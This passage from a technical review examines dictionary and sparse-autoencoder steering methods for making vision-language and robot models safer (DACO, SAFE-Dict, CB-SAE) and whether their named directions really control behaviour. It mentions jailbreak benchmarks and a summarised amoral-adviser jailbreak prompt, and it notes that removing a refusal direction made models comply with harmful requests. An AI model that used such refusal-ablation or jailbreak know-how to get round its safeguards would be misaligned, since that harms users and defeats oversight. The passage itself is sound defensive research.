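PaCE has to solve this minimization problem for every hidden state it edits. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a function that computes the coefficients directly, and it learns the dictionary at the same time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives the standard form, which in this notation is

c = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

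ĥ = W_dec · c + b_dec

The encoder turns the hidden state h into a much longer list of coefficients c. The function σ can, for example, set negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state as ĥ. Each column of W_dec is a direction, called a feature, and its entry in c is the amount of that feature in h. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖c‖₁

over a large collection of hidden states. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and allows only a fixed number of nonzero coefficients. To steer with an SAE, researchers add a multiple of a feature to the hidden state or subtract the amount already there.

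Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without reference to human concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear classifiers without known labels, so someone still has to work out what each feature stands for.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data.

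### How DACO builds and labels its dictionary

Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control (DACO), which Luo and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, combines a dictionary of named concepts with an SAE and applies both to VLMs. The concepts come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Luo and colleagues took one noun from each group and removed duplicates, leaving 15,661 concepts.

The researchers then matched these concepts with more than 400,000 captioned images. CLIP scored how well each concept fitted the caption and the image, and they ranked the pairs by

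distance = √(−(ln s_image + ln s_text))

The ranking depends on the product of the two scores, so it favours pairs in which both the caption and the image fit. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

For each concept, Luo and colleagues used the 50 best pairs as positive examples and 50 random pairs from the worst quarter as negative ones. The concept's vector is the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states at the last input token. They computed a separate dictionary for each of layers 15 to 19.

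A stronger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then rated how strongly each concept should be removed as harmful or preserved as desirable. Its instructions included worked examples. "Weapon" scored 0.98 for removal, and "refusal" scored 0.99 for preservation.

The concept vectors also provided the starting values for the SAE's decoder. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the SAE has 14,336 features, so at least 1,325 of the concepts could not have a feature of their own. Training then changes every feature to improve the reconstruction, so a feature that started as the vector for "weapon" may come to represent something else.

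DACO therefore labels the features again after training. It averages the vectors of the top-ranked undesirable concepts into one centroid and does the same for the desirable concepts. A feature counts as undesirable if its cosine distance from the undesirable centroid is at most 0.11, and as desirable if it is within the same distance of the desirable centroid. All other features stay unlabeled.

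This makes DACO less fine-grained than the size of its dictionary suggests. If cosine distance means 1 minus cosine similarity, as it usually does, every undesirable feature has a similarity of at least 0.89 to the same centroid, so any two have a similarity of at least 0.58 to each other. The method edits a cluster of features around one average harmful direction and does not edit harmful features that point in other directions.

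### The steering rule

While the model writes its answer, DACO computes the coefficients c for the current hidden state and adds a correction:

h′ = h + Σ ĉᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the i-th feature, and ĉᵢ is

- −cᵢ if the feature is undesirable, which removes it
- 0.7 if the feature is desirable
- 0 otherwise.

The method applies this correction at all five layers for the first 50 tokens of the answer. Because it adds the correction to the original state, anything the SAE fails to reconstruct is preserved.

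Suppose the earlier example also has a desirable feature with the direction (0, 1). The state (1.6, 0.8) becomes (1.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 1.5). A harmless request about cooking, with the state (0.6, 0.8), also becomes (0.6, 1.5), because DACO adds the desirable features to every input. This part of the rule is ordinary activation addition with a fixed vector. Luo and colleagues found that increasing the vector's strength made answers safer but lowered MMMU scores, so at least some of DACO's effect comes from the fixed vector.

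### How well DACO worked

The main comparison used MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV. In the results below for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the automatic judge Qwen3Guard scored each answer 1 if safe, 0.5 if controversial and 0 if unsafe.

| Method | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV | MMMU | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.652 | 0.543 | 0.546 | – |
| Safety prompt | 0.711 | 0.622 | 0.516 | – |
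| Activation addition | 0.735 | 0.675 | 0.441 | 10.82% |
| Sparse coding without an SAE | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.496 | 49.44% |
| DACO | 0.984 | 0.841 | 0.521 | 14.62% |

DACO had the best safety scores and lost less general ability than the other two steering methods. Its SAE computed the coefficients for a token in 0.0017 seconds, compared with 0.0772 seconds for the minimization used in sparse coding. In a separate test, DACO made the model only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

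DACO's advantage over sparse coding on MM-SafetyBench was smaller for the other two models. InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.987 with DACO and 0.983 with sparse coding, and LLaVA-1.6 scored 0.995 and 0.954. On JailBreakV, LLaVA-1.6 scored clearly higher with DACO, at 0.803 against 0.690 with sparse coding. InternVL3.5's MMMU score fell from 0.663 to 0.620 with DACO, a larger loss than Qwen's.

These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the SAE, because sparse coding only removes undesirable concepts, while DACO also adds desirable ones. To separate the two effects, one could run DACO with the added strength set to zero, or add the same desirable vector to the sparse-coding method. The activation-addition baseline uses 20 directions from the dictionary, all at a strength of 0.7, and might have been more competitive with a better choice of directions or strength.

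With the TopK design, starting the SAE from the named concepts modestly raised the JailBreakV score, from 0.822 to 0.841, and the MMMU score, from 0.505 to 0.521. Even with an ordinary starting point, the SAE did better than sparse coding on both measures. Using text-only examples in the dictionary, without images, lowered the JailBreakV score from a second judge from 0.903 to 0.848.

Sparse coding made Qwen safer by removing harmful concepts alone. Removal could in principle make a model less safe, because a model presumably needs some internal sign of danger to refuse, and Arditi and colleagues made models comply with harmful requests by removing a refusal direction. In the edited layers, then, removal must reduce harmful content in Qwen's answers more than it weakens the model's tendency to refuse.

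The steered answers are not always coherent. In one example from the supplement to Luo and colleagues' paper, the jailbreak prompt is a request to play an amoral adviser and explain how to conquer a small country. With DACO, the model declines, but first writes, "I always don't think that is just a joke."

The supplement also describes using the features for fine-tuning, which avoids the extra time per token. The researchers grouped the features into 64 clusters and used the cluster centres as starting values for LoRA. On a held-out part of their JailBreakV data, this gave a safety score of 0.908, compared with 0.872 for ordinary LoRA.

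### Whether DACO's features mean what their labels say

Luo and colleagues offer two main kinds of evidence that the dictionary is meaningful. The first is *neighbourhood purity*, the share of a highly rated concept's nearest neighbours that are also highly rated. For the 1% of concepts that the expert model rated most desirable, the single nearest neighbour was also in the top 1% in 72.3% of cases, as were 34.7% of the ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 1%. The second is that vectors for similar things formed visible clusters, such as one for food that included "taco" and "omelet".

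This shows that similar concepts have similar vectors, but the way the researchers built the dictionary makes that likely. They used 50 positive examples for each of 15,661 concepts, or about 783,000 in total, drawn from just over 400,000 pairs. Many pairs must therefore be used for more than one concept, and related concepts are the most likely to share them. The expert model also received these examples when it gave its ratings. Purity could be high even if the VLM did not use these directions when it answered.

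The other evidence comes from harmful queries, for which the researchers listed the nine SAE features with the largest coefficients and named each after its nearest concept vector. For a query about economic harm, the names were "criminal record", "approbation", "trial", "localization", "quotation", "assessment", "franchise", "aggressiveness" and "capitalization". For a request to write a ransom email, the names included "criminal record", "money laundering" and "aggressiveness", but also "questionnaire", "promptness" and "shooting script".

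Luo and colleagues say that the most active features match the intent of the queries. Some of the names do, but "franchise" and "capitalization" are hard to connect with a harmful purpose. The names also aren't unique. "Capitalization" is the nearest name for both feature 13430 in the first list and feature 7748 in the second, and two features also share the name "quotation".

The "aggressiveness" feature was among the most active in all three published examples. It could be detecting harmful requests, or it could be active for most requests, so a fairer test would include harmless queries. The feature lists also come from an SAE trained with the ‖c‖₁ penalty, while the main safety results use the TopK version.

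A feature may not have the effect suggested by the name of its nearest vector, even if that name is correct. The nearest vector may be far away, and the published lists don't give the distances. Even if it is close, later layers may respond to the part of the feature that differs from it. Suppose the vector for "violence" is (1, 0), and a nearby feature is (0.9, 0.44), with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. If the model's tendency to refuse depends only on the second coordinate, changing the feature affects refusal, but changing the vector for "violence" does not.

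Third, a named vector may not represent the concept it is named after. The instructions to the expert model illustrate "refusal" with captions such as "i take no credit for this art" and "i am currently not speaking to you". A vector computed from pictures with such captions might have nothing to do with declining a harmful request. If it does make the model decline, adding it as a "desirable concept" is the same as refusal steering.

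Testing the features' effects experimentally would answer these questions better than measuring distances. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that in text-only language models, features that respond to a concept in the input are often poor at producing it in the output.

In their supplement, Luo and colleagues vary the expert model, the image retrieval system and the type of examples, but none of the experiments there steers with random features or shuffles the "desirable" and "undesirable" labels. Such controls matter because random features can do surprisingly well on standard tests. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of an SAE at random values, it scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained one. DACO's safety scores are good evidence that the whole procedure makes harmful answers less common, but they don't show that its named concepts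 are responsible.

### Concept shift vectors

Named concepts can also describe how fine-tuning changes a model. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (ICCV 2025), Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues collected LLaVA's hidden states for images whose captions contained a given word, such as "bus", and divided these states into 20 clusters. They treated the average of each cluster as a concept and interpreted it by looking at the images closest to it and the words it made most likely in the model's output layer.

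They then fine-tuned LLaVA to pay more attention to places, colours or sentiments. The *concept shift vector* for cluster k is the average change in its members' hidden states:

Δₖ = mean(state after fine-tuning − state before)

Adding Δₖ to the original concept gives an estimate of the fine-tuned one. For example, if a cluster has the states (1, 2) and (3, 2) before fine-tuning and (2, 4) and (4, 4) afterwards, the original concept is (2, 2), the shift Δₖ is (1, 2), and the estimate is (3, 4).

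For most concepts, the estimate shared more words with the matching concept in the fine-tuned model than the original did. This is partly due to arithmetic, because the sum (3, 4) is the average of the two states after fine-tuning. The estimate is exact whenever the same examples stay together in one cluster. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning leaves many clusters largely intact, which is a weaker finding than showing that the method can reproduce fine-tuning on new inputs.

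The same clusters can provide steering vectors without fine-tuning. Subtracting one concept from another gives a direction that should turn the first into the second. Khayatan and colleagues used such directions to replace gendered words in captions, such as "man", with neutral ones, such as "person". In LLaVA-1.5, a single vector for all captions changed 232 of 794 gendered terms, while separate vectors for each concept changed 632. The gain was smaller in Idefics2, from 237 to 315 of 815. This supports the view that several specific directions can work better than one average direction, although replacing gendered words is a much simpler task than making outputs safe.

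The safety test used neither fine-tuning nor a dictionary. The steering vector for Qwen2-VL was the difference between two averages, one from harmful text requests with a blank image that the model had refused, and the other from requests with a malicious image that it had answered. Adding this vector at layer 19 reduced the number of harmful requests the model answered from 45 to 5 out of 100. When the requests asked how to *prevent* the harmful activity, the number of answers counted as helpful fell only from 100 to 97.

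The researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so both results are approximate. They found that the three apparent refusals to help with prevention were useful answers containing phrases such as "not acceptable". The same search could also count a harmful answer as a refusal, since the list includes "positivity", "legal ways" and "my purpose".

The vector doesn't isolate harmfulness either, because the two groups differ in their images, their wording and whether the model refused. Like CMRM, it depends on a model that already refuses harmful text. With a blank image, Qwen2-VL answered 105 of 733 harmful requests, while LLaVA-1.5 answered 668.

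This simple vector can nonetheless compete with a large dictionary. When Luo and colleagues adapted it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored 0.909 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.772 on JailBreakV with the Qwen3Guard judge. Both scores are higher than those of sparse coding with more than 15,000 named concepts, but lower than DACO's. The vector had an advantage on MM-SafetyBench because its examples came from a held-out part of that benchmark.

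### SAFE-Dict for models that control robots

Vision-language-action models turn an image and an instruction into a robot's movements, so they can do physical harm without writing a harmful sentence. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply sparse coding to these models and to VLMs that plan a robot's actions. They argue that a small dictionary can be enough here, because a household robot can cause harm in fewer ways than a chatbot. Their default dictionary has 128 concepts.

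A VLM first lists the objects in the training scenes, such as a bowl, a knife or a container of gasoline. A language model then writes roughly 40 robot instructions for each object and gives the object a harmfulness weight w between 0 and 1. The method runs the instructions through the robot's model and takes the first principal component of the resulting hidden states as the concept direction.

A weakness of this step is that it doesn't compare instructions that mention gasoline with instructions that don't. As with CMRM, standard PCA would subtract the average, which here is whatever all the gasoline instructions have in common. The paper's mathematical argument uses a version without this subtraction, but that version can also pick up features common to every instruction.

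When the robot receives a new instruction, SAFE-Dict finds sparse coefficients z for its hidden state and computes a risk score:

s = Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|

If the score s exceeds 0.85, the method reduces the coefficients of the eight riskiest concepts by 60% and leaves the rest of the hidden state the same. The score uses the absolute values of the coefficients because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Suppose gasoline has a weight of 0.9 and a coefficient of 1, and stove has a weight of 0.2 and a coefficient of −0.5. The score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the coefficients shrink to 0.4 and −0.2.

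Wen and colleagues tested this on Libero-Harm, a set of simulated household tasks that they made dangerous, for example by asking the robot to put a can of gasoline on a lit stove. The attack success rate is the percentage of trials in which the robot carried out the dangerous action. Clean success is the percentage of ordinary tasks it completed.

| Model and defence | Attack success | Clean success |
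|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, none | 84.7 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA, safety prompt | 41.2 | 67.4 |
| OpenVLA, SAFE-Dict | 7.8 | 75.8 |
| π0.5, none | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| π0.5, safety prompt | 44.5 | 69.2 |
| π0.5, SAFE-Dict | 9.1 | 76.9 |

A robot that drops the can or fails to find it also counts as safe, so the low attack success rates don't show that the robot recognized the danger. Weakening the concept of the object it is supposed to pick up could easily cause either failure.

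In one of the paper's controls, Wen and colleagues gave every concept the same weight, so that a bowl counted as much as gasoline, and OpenVLA's attack success rate was still only 8.4%. The harmfulness weights made more difference to ordinary performance. On IS-Bench, a test of longer household tasks, the model completed 66.5% of tasks without any defence, 59.2% with the original weights and 52.1% with equal ones.

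SAFE-Dict also raised the safe success rate on IS-Bench from 27.3% to 72.5%. The paper defines this rate as the share of tasks completed safely, but it can't be 72.5% when only 59.2% of tasks were completed at all. If the rate is the share of completed tasks that were safe, then about 43% of all tasks were completed safely with SAFE-Dict, compared with 18% without it.

SAFE-Dict also worked against some jailbreaks. On BadRobot, which disguises harmful instructions, it lowered the attack success rate of Llama-3.2-Vision from 73.83% to 6.30%. The method was less effective when its dictionary was built from different tasks than the ones it was tested on. On Libero-Harm, a dictionary built from IS-Bench lowered Qwen2.5-VL's rate from 73.4% to 27.6%, compared with 10.9% for one built from Libero-Harm itself. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss hazards that the dictionary doesn't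 cover.

They tested the meaning of the directions more directly than Luo and colleagues did. For seven concepts, they retrieved the ten new examples with the largest coefficients and checked whether each example matched the concept. On average, 88% matched, compared with 26% for random directions and 31% for shuffled labels. A single list of ten can only give a multiple of 10%, so scores such as 87% for "bleach bottle" must be averages over several lists that the paper doesn't describe.

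In another experiment, they weakened the concept for only one object at a time. This reduced dangerous behaviour on tasks involving that object by 49.7 to 63.5 percentage points, depending on the object. Success on similar harmless tasks fell by at most 1.7 points.

This is the best evidence from any of these dictionary methods that a named direction affects the behaviour it should. But the method changed the hidden state only when the overall risk score was high, so the robot may have done well on the harmless tasks because the edit was rarely applied. Weakening "scissors" during the gasoline tasks would be a better control. If the robot then failed as often as it did when the researchers weakened "gasoline", the label would not explain the effect.

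## Does a direction control what its label says?

Wen and colleagues retrieved new examples to see which inputs give a robot concept a large coefficient, and weakened the concept to see how it affects the robot's behaviour. The two tests can disagree. For example, a feature can be active whenever a picture contains a weapon, but turning it up may not make the model mention weapons or refuse.

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder vector e, which determines how active the feature is for a hidden state h, and a decoder vector d. Steering adds a multiple of d to h. People usually label a feature by looking at inputs that make e · h large, but the effect of steering depends on d and on what the later layers do with it. For example, suppose e and d are both (1, 0) and a picture of a gun gives h = (3, 1), so the "weapon" feature has an activity of 3. Adding 10d changes h to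 (13, 1), but if the layers that produce the answer use only the second coordinate, the answer stays the same.

A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, gives an example from a text-only model. When the model is asked "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seem related to blue, judging by the words they make more likely. The post collects ten groups of three to five features that look alike in this way. In each group, only one feature changed the answer when researchers multiplied its activity by a negative number. The researchers chose the groups to illustrate this, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are.

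### Scoring features for interpretability and steerability

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) examines how common such mismatches are in a VLM. It scores all 65,536 features of an SAE for both reading and control. The SAE works on the hidden states of CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B, before the picture reaches the language model.

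The *interpretability* score measures how well a word describes when a feature is active. The researchers record the feature's activity on a large set of images, and CLIP rates how well each of 1,197 words fits each image. A tool called CLIP-Dissect then labels the feature with the word whose ratings best match the feature's activity. The score is the closeness of that match.

To compute the *steerability* score, they give LLaVA a blank white picture and ask it to say in exactly one word what the picture shows. They set the feature to a high fixed value at every patch, use the SAE's decoder to rebuild the hidden states, and pass these to the rest of LLaVA. The score is how similar LLaVA's answer is in meaning to the feature's label.

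One feature labeled "Dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "Dishwasher". A feature labeled "Rubble" produced "Shadow", one labeled "Plant" produced "Fruit", and one labeled "File cabinet" produced "Fax". Kulkarni and colleagues divided all the features at the average of each score:

| | Below-average steerability | Above-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
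| Above-average interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

About 81% of the features were therefore below average on at least one score. This is only slightly more than the 75% expected if the two scores were unrelated and each split the features in half.

A clear label is weak evidence that a feature will steer well. Among features with above-average interpretability, 49% also had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the other features. In UnCLIP, a model that generates images from images, the relationship was reversed, with 45% of the more interpretable features steering well and 58% of the less interpretable ones.

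The choice of threshold changes the totals considerably. When Kulkarni and colleagues lowered the steerability threshold to the average for CLIP's own units, without an SAE, the share of LLaVA's features that scored high on both measures rose from 19% to 29%. But the link between the scores remained weak, since 75% of the more interpretable features and 71% of the others passed the lower threshold.

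A low steerability score can also come from a bad label. If the feature labeled "Rubble" really responds to the dark gaps between stones, "Shadow" is the right answer and the label is wrong. The score alone doesn't show whether the label is wrong or the label is correct but the feature doesn't control the output. The score is also based only on one-word answers about a blank picture, and a feature might behave differently with a real photograph.

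An operator who wants to steer a particular concept may find no feature for it, even in a very large dictionary. By the researchers' count, the SAE represented 96.3% of the 1,197 words used for labeling but 28.0% of a list of 20,000 common English words. It also missed 27% and 45% of the concepts on two lists related to ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train the SAE.

### Replacing weak features with chosen concepts

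Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy, the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE), starts from the trained SAE and its scores:

1. Add each feature's interpretability and steerability scores, keep the 30,000 features with the highest totals, and delete the rest.
2. Take a list of concepts chosen by the user, drop the ones that the remaining features already represent, and give each of the others a new unit.
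3. Train the new units while keeping the retained features fixed.

There were about 2,200 new units in the main LLaVA experiment. The rebuilt hidden state combines both parts:

v̂ = D · z + D_c · top₅(c) + b

Here z holds the activities of the retained features and c holds the values of the new concepts. D and D_c are the two decoders, and b is a constant. The function top₅ keeps the five largest concept values and sets the others to zero. This is not a concept bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' strict sense, because the retained features also pass information on.

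Training alternates between three goals. One is to bring v̂ close to the original hidden state, which repairs the damage done by deleting features. Another is to make the concept values match the ratings that a smaller CLIP model gives each image, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

The remaining goal is meant to improve steerability. The system feeds v̂ back into the concept encoder and adjusts the decoder until the encoder recovers the right concept values. Because this step doesn't involve LLaVA, the decoder learns to represent a concept in a form that the concept encoder can recover, but LLaVA's language model may not respond to that form. This may be why the step raised steerability by only 2.9%.

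The paper reports average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability over an ordinary SAE, across two versions of LLaVA and UnCLIP. These are relative gains on scores that run from 0 to 1. For example, steerability with the white picture rose from 0.203 to 0.250 in LLaVA-1.5.

The 14.5% figure seems to come from an arithmetic mistake. For the second version of LLaVA, the two steerability measures rose by about 7.3% and 6.8%, and the paper reports their sum, 14.0%, as their average. With the correct average, the overall gain is about 12.2%.

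Most of the steerability gain comes from deleting features, as the separate scores for LLaVA-1.5 show:

| Group of features | Interpretability | Steerability, white picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Retained features | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.250 |

The retained features are unchanged. Their average is higher because it no longer includes the weak features. The new units have clearer labels than the retained features but steer less well. However, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that these units cover the concepts the SAE had failed to learn, which are probably harder. Some fail outright. The unit trained for "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer", and the one for "paper clip" made it answer "pole".

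Steering toward a labelled concept may also work in one model but fail in another. For 1,329 concepts with units in both LLaVA and UnCLIP, the correlation between the two sets of steerability scores was only 0.06. The two systems use different versions of CLIP, which may partly explain the low correlation.

Kulkarni and colleagues report no results for a safety concept such as "harmful" and did not use a harm benchmark. Their method works in the image encoder, which never receives the user's question, so a feature there could represent a gun in the picture but not whether the request is dangerous. Refusal directions and DACO's features are in the language model, where the share of mismatches could be higher or lower. Researchers could compute a similar pair of scores for DACO's features, whose names come from the nearest concept vector.

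### Directions that detect harm but do not control refusal

*Compositional Unalignment* provides more direct evidence about safety. It studies requests that are dangerous only when combined with an image. In one example, a user with cold hands asks for the warmest place to put them, and the picture shows a fire. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to handle such requests safely, and it then did so in 76.2% of the test cases.

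The researchers used nine standard methods, including the difference of means, to find directions in the hidden states that distinguish dangerous pairs from harmless ones. Several directions separated the two groups perfectly. They then removed each direction and checked whether the model still answered safely.

The best detectors had little control over the answers. Removing either of two perfect detectors lowered the share of safe answers by 2.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 10.5. Removing the difference of means, the usual choice for refusal steering, lowered it by 11.7 points, about as much as removing random directions. A few methods had much larger effects but also damaged the model's ability to write. After one such removal, only 5.5% of answers were coherent.

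The paper concludes that recognizing the danger and refusing are separate in the model. This goes a little further than the experiment, which tests only whether the model needs each direction. If the hidden state carries the same information along other directions, removing a direction the model uses may change nothing. Adding the directions to harmless inputs would test whether they can produce a refusal. Random directions also separated the dangerous pairs from the harmless ones better than chance, so the two groups may differ in other ways that a detector could pick up.

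In the same paper, a direction chosen for its effect on whether the model refuses or complies controlled the answers much better than one chosen for detection. This may help explain why Arditi and colleagues succeeded with a simple difference of means in text-only models. They also selected for control, by computing many candidate vectors and keeping the one that best switched refusal on and off.

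*Compositional Unalignment* cites six other papers from 2026 in which classifiers used directions to identify something in the hidden states, but the directions reportedly had no causal effect. The papers' topics include hallucination, refusal and the perception of several kinds of input. *Compositional Unalignment* also cites *Steering LLMs?*, in which the difference of means was the best method for detecting concepts in text-only models but was worse than other methods at steering.

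Results from text-only models also suggest that the opposite mismatch is common, where a vector steers towards a concept but doesn't match the feature named after it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla computed steering vectors for 950 concepts in the small language model Gemma-2-2B-IT, using four methods at five layers, then used an SAE to break each vector down into features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Either the vectors steer by some route other than the concept, or the SAE lacks an accurate feature for many of these concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues' results on missing concepts make the second explanation plausible.

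A direction may also change a model's self-reports without changing its behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four language models as the models either answered a questionnaire about taking risks or performed a task that involved risk. Largely separate directions controlled the questionnaire answers and the behavior in the task. If the same is true of safety, steering could raise a VLM's rating of how harmful a request is without making the VLM more likely to refuse it.

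Detection and control are sometimes related. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better on datasets whose positive and negative examples had well-separated hidden states. Good separation is therefore a reason to try a direction, but finding out what the direction controls requires steering with it.

### One vector that steers four tasks

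A direction that steers a model as intended at one strength may not do so at another. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes two experiments on text-only language models that challenge the idea that a direction has one meaning.

In one experiment, a single vector v was trained by gradient descent to steer a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. One task was writing with negative sentiment. Adding α₁v steered the model towards only the first task, adding α₂v towards only the second, and so on. In another experiment, two vectors were trained to steer towards one task each, and their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task.

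These results contradict two assumptions that Hewitt takes from a 2024 note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. The first, *intensity as scaling*, is that a larger multiple of a feature's direction represents more of that feature. The second, *composition as addition*, is that the sum of two features' directions represents both features together.

A small invented example shows how a network could violate the first assumption. Let a be the strength of the vector, and suppose a later layer contains two units:

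unit 1 = max(0, 1 − |a − 1|)

unit 2 = max(0, 1 − |a − 3|)

At a = 1, unit 1 has the value 1 and unit 2 has the value 0. At a = 3, unit 1 has the value 0 and unit 2 has the value 1. If each unit triggers a different behaviour, increasing the strength a from 1 to 3 replaces the first behaviour with the second.

The second assumption can fail in a similar way. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and suppose three units use the coordinates x and y of the added vector:

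| Unit | Formula | v₁ | v₂ | v₁ + v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | max(0, x − 2y) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2 | max(0, y − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 3 | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each vector activates its own task, but their sum activates only the third task. Hewitt's vectors may work differently, but ordinary feed-forward layers can compute functions like these.

For a safety method, this means that a label checked at one strength may be wrong at another, and that checking features one at a time may not predict their combined effect. DACO and SAFE-Dict both change several concepts at once. Their benchmarks measured the full intervention, so the results don't depend on either of Olah's assumptions, but the explanation that the model became safer because these particular concepts changed does.

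One reply is that Hewitt's vectors are unusual. He searched a space with thousands of dimensions for a vector that would do four unrelated things, and finding one doesn't show that vectors found in other ways behave like this. A refusal vector computed by contrasting examples wasn't chosen to have unrelated effects. Similarly, someone can alter a photograph's pixels to cause a jailbreak, but that is little evidence of what ordinary photographs do.

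Hewitt anticipates this reply and rejects it. He sees no reason to call a difference of means, or a vector from an SAE, more natural than a vector found by gradient descent. He argues that an average of hidden states is also an odd object in a high-dimensional space, and that trained vectors generally steer better and damage the text less. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples. He accepts that such a definition may exist.

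*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering worked better when the differences in hidden states between paired contrasting examples pointed in similar directions. This agreement can be measured and comes from how the model processes ordinary text, so it may be one place to start. A vector trained to switch between four tasks would probably not match the differences for any one of them. But agreement between examples doesn't guarantee that the average vector has the same effect at every strength.

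The reply is also weaker for methods that learn their interventions, such as CR-VLM and L2S. Their interventions are more constrained than Hewitt's vectors because their training targets come from contrasting texts, but neither method guarantees that the resulting change has a single meaning.

The disagreement is mostly about how often this happens, which an experiment could measure. Researchers could vary the strength of ordinary refusal vectors in small steps and record many behaviours besides refusal, such as sentiment, topic and factual accuracy. D'Incà and colleagues did part of this when they varied the strength of MARS's refusal direction, but the side effects they found were milder than a vector that switches to an unrelated task.

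Hewitt's results are compatible with the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some concepts have directions. He doesn't claim that every direction behaves like the ones he trained. He advises researchers to stop assuming linearity by default and to judge an intervention by testing its effects thoroughly.

### Single neurons as steering vectors

The directions so far come from labeled examples, gradient descent or a trained dictionary. A model also contains ready-made directions in its MLPs, the feed-forward networks in each layer. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

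MLP(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) · wᵢ

Here aᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i, which depends on the input, and wᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron contributes. To steer with a neuron, a researcher adds a multiple of wᵢ to the hidden state. Finding wᵢ requires no training because it is one column of the model's weights.

Interpretability researchers had largely given up on single neurons, partly because the same neuron is often active for unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the model's output as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron is active for prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of when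 the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

The sign also matters. This neuron promotes "John" when its activity is negative, so the model effectively adds −w, and steering with +w would probably make "John" less likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests neurons on safety tasks in open-weight language models. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automatically generated descriptions, and estimates of what their output vectors contribute. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than searches based on keywords or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers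 trained on labeled examples.

If untrained neurons steer this well, successful steering is weak evidence that a trained dictionary has found the concepts a model uses. The result covers only text, and a VLM's neurons might respond differently to visual tokens. The neurons were weaker detectors than trained classifiers but competitive at steering, perhaps because Shone and Dunlap chose them partly by the neurons' output vectors. *Compositional Unalignment* found the opposite pattern, in which the directions that best detected danger had almost no control over the answer.

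## Where in the model the safety verdict forms

Good detectors of danger can fail to control the answer, possibly because researchers look for them at layers or positions the answer does not depend on. In October 2026, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues first traced how the information that decides a safety verdict moves through a VLM, and only then looked for a direction at the point where that information reaches the answer.

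### Pairs that differ in one word or one region

This kind of tracing needs two inputs that are almost identical but should get opposite verdicts. The researchers built 117 such pairs, which they call SSU-Bench, for "Safe + Safe → Unsafe". In the 57 text pairs, the image stays the same and one word of the request changes. For example, with a photograph of a cliff edge, the user asks either "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In the 60 image pairs, the request stays the same and one region of the image changes, for example to turn a traffic light red or add a crack to a helmet. The region covers a median of 2.65% of the image, and every pixel outside it is identical. Two annotators checked that each image and each request was harmless by itself.

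Every image pair also has a *perception question*, such as "Is the traffic light red?", which tests whether the model can detect the change.

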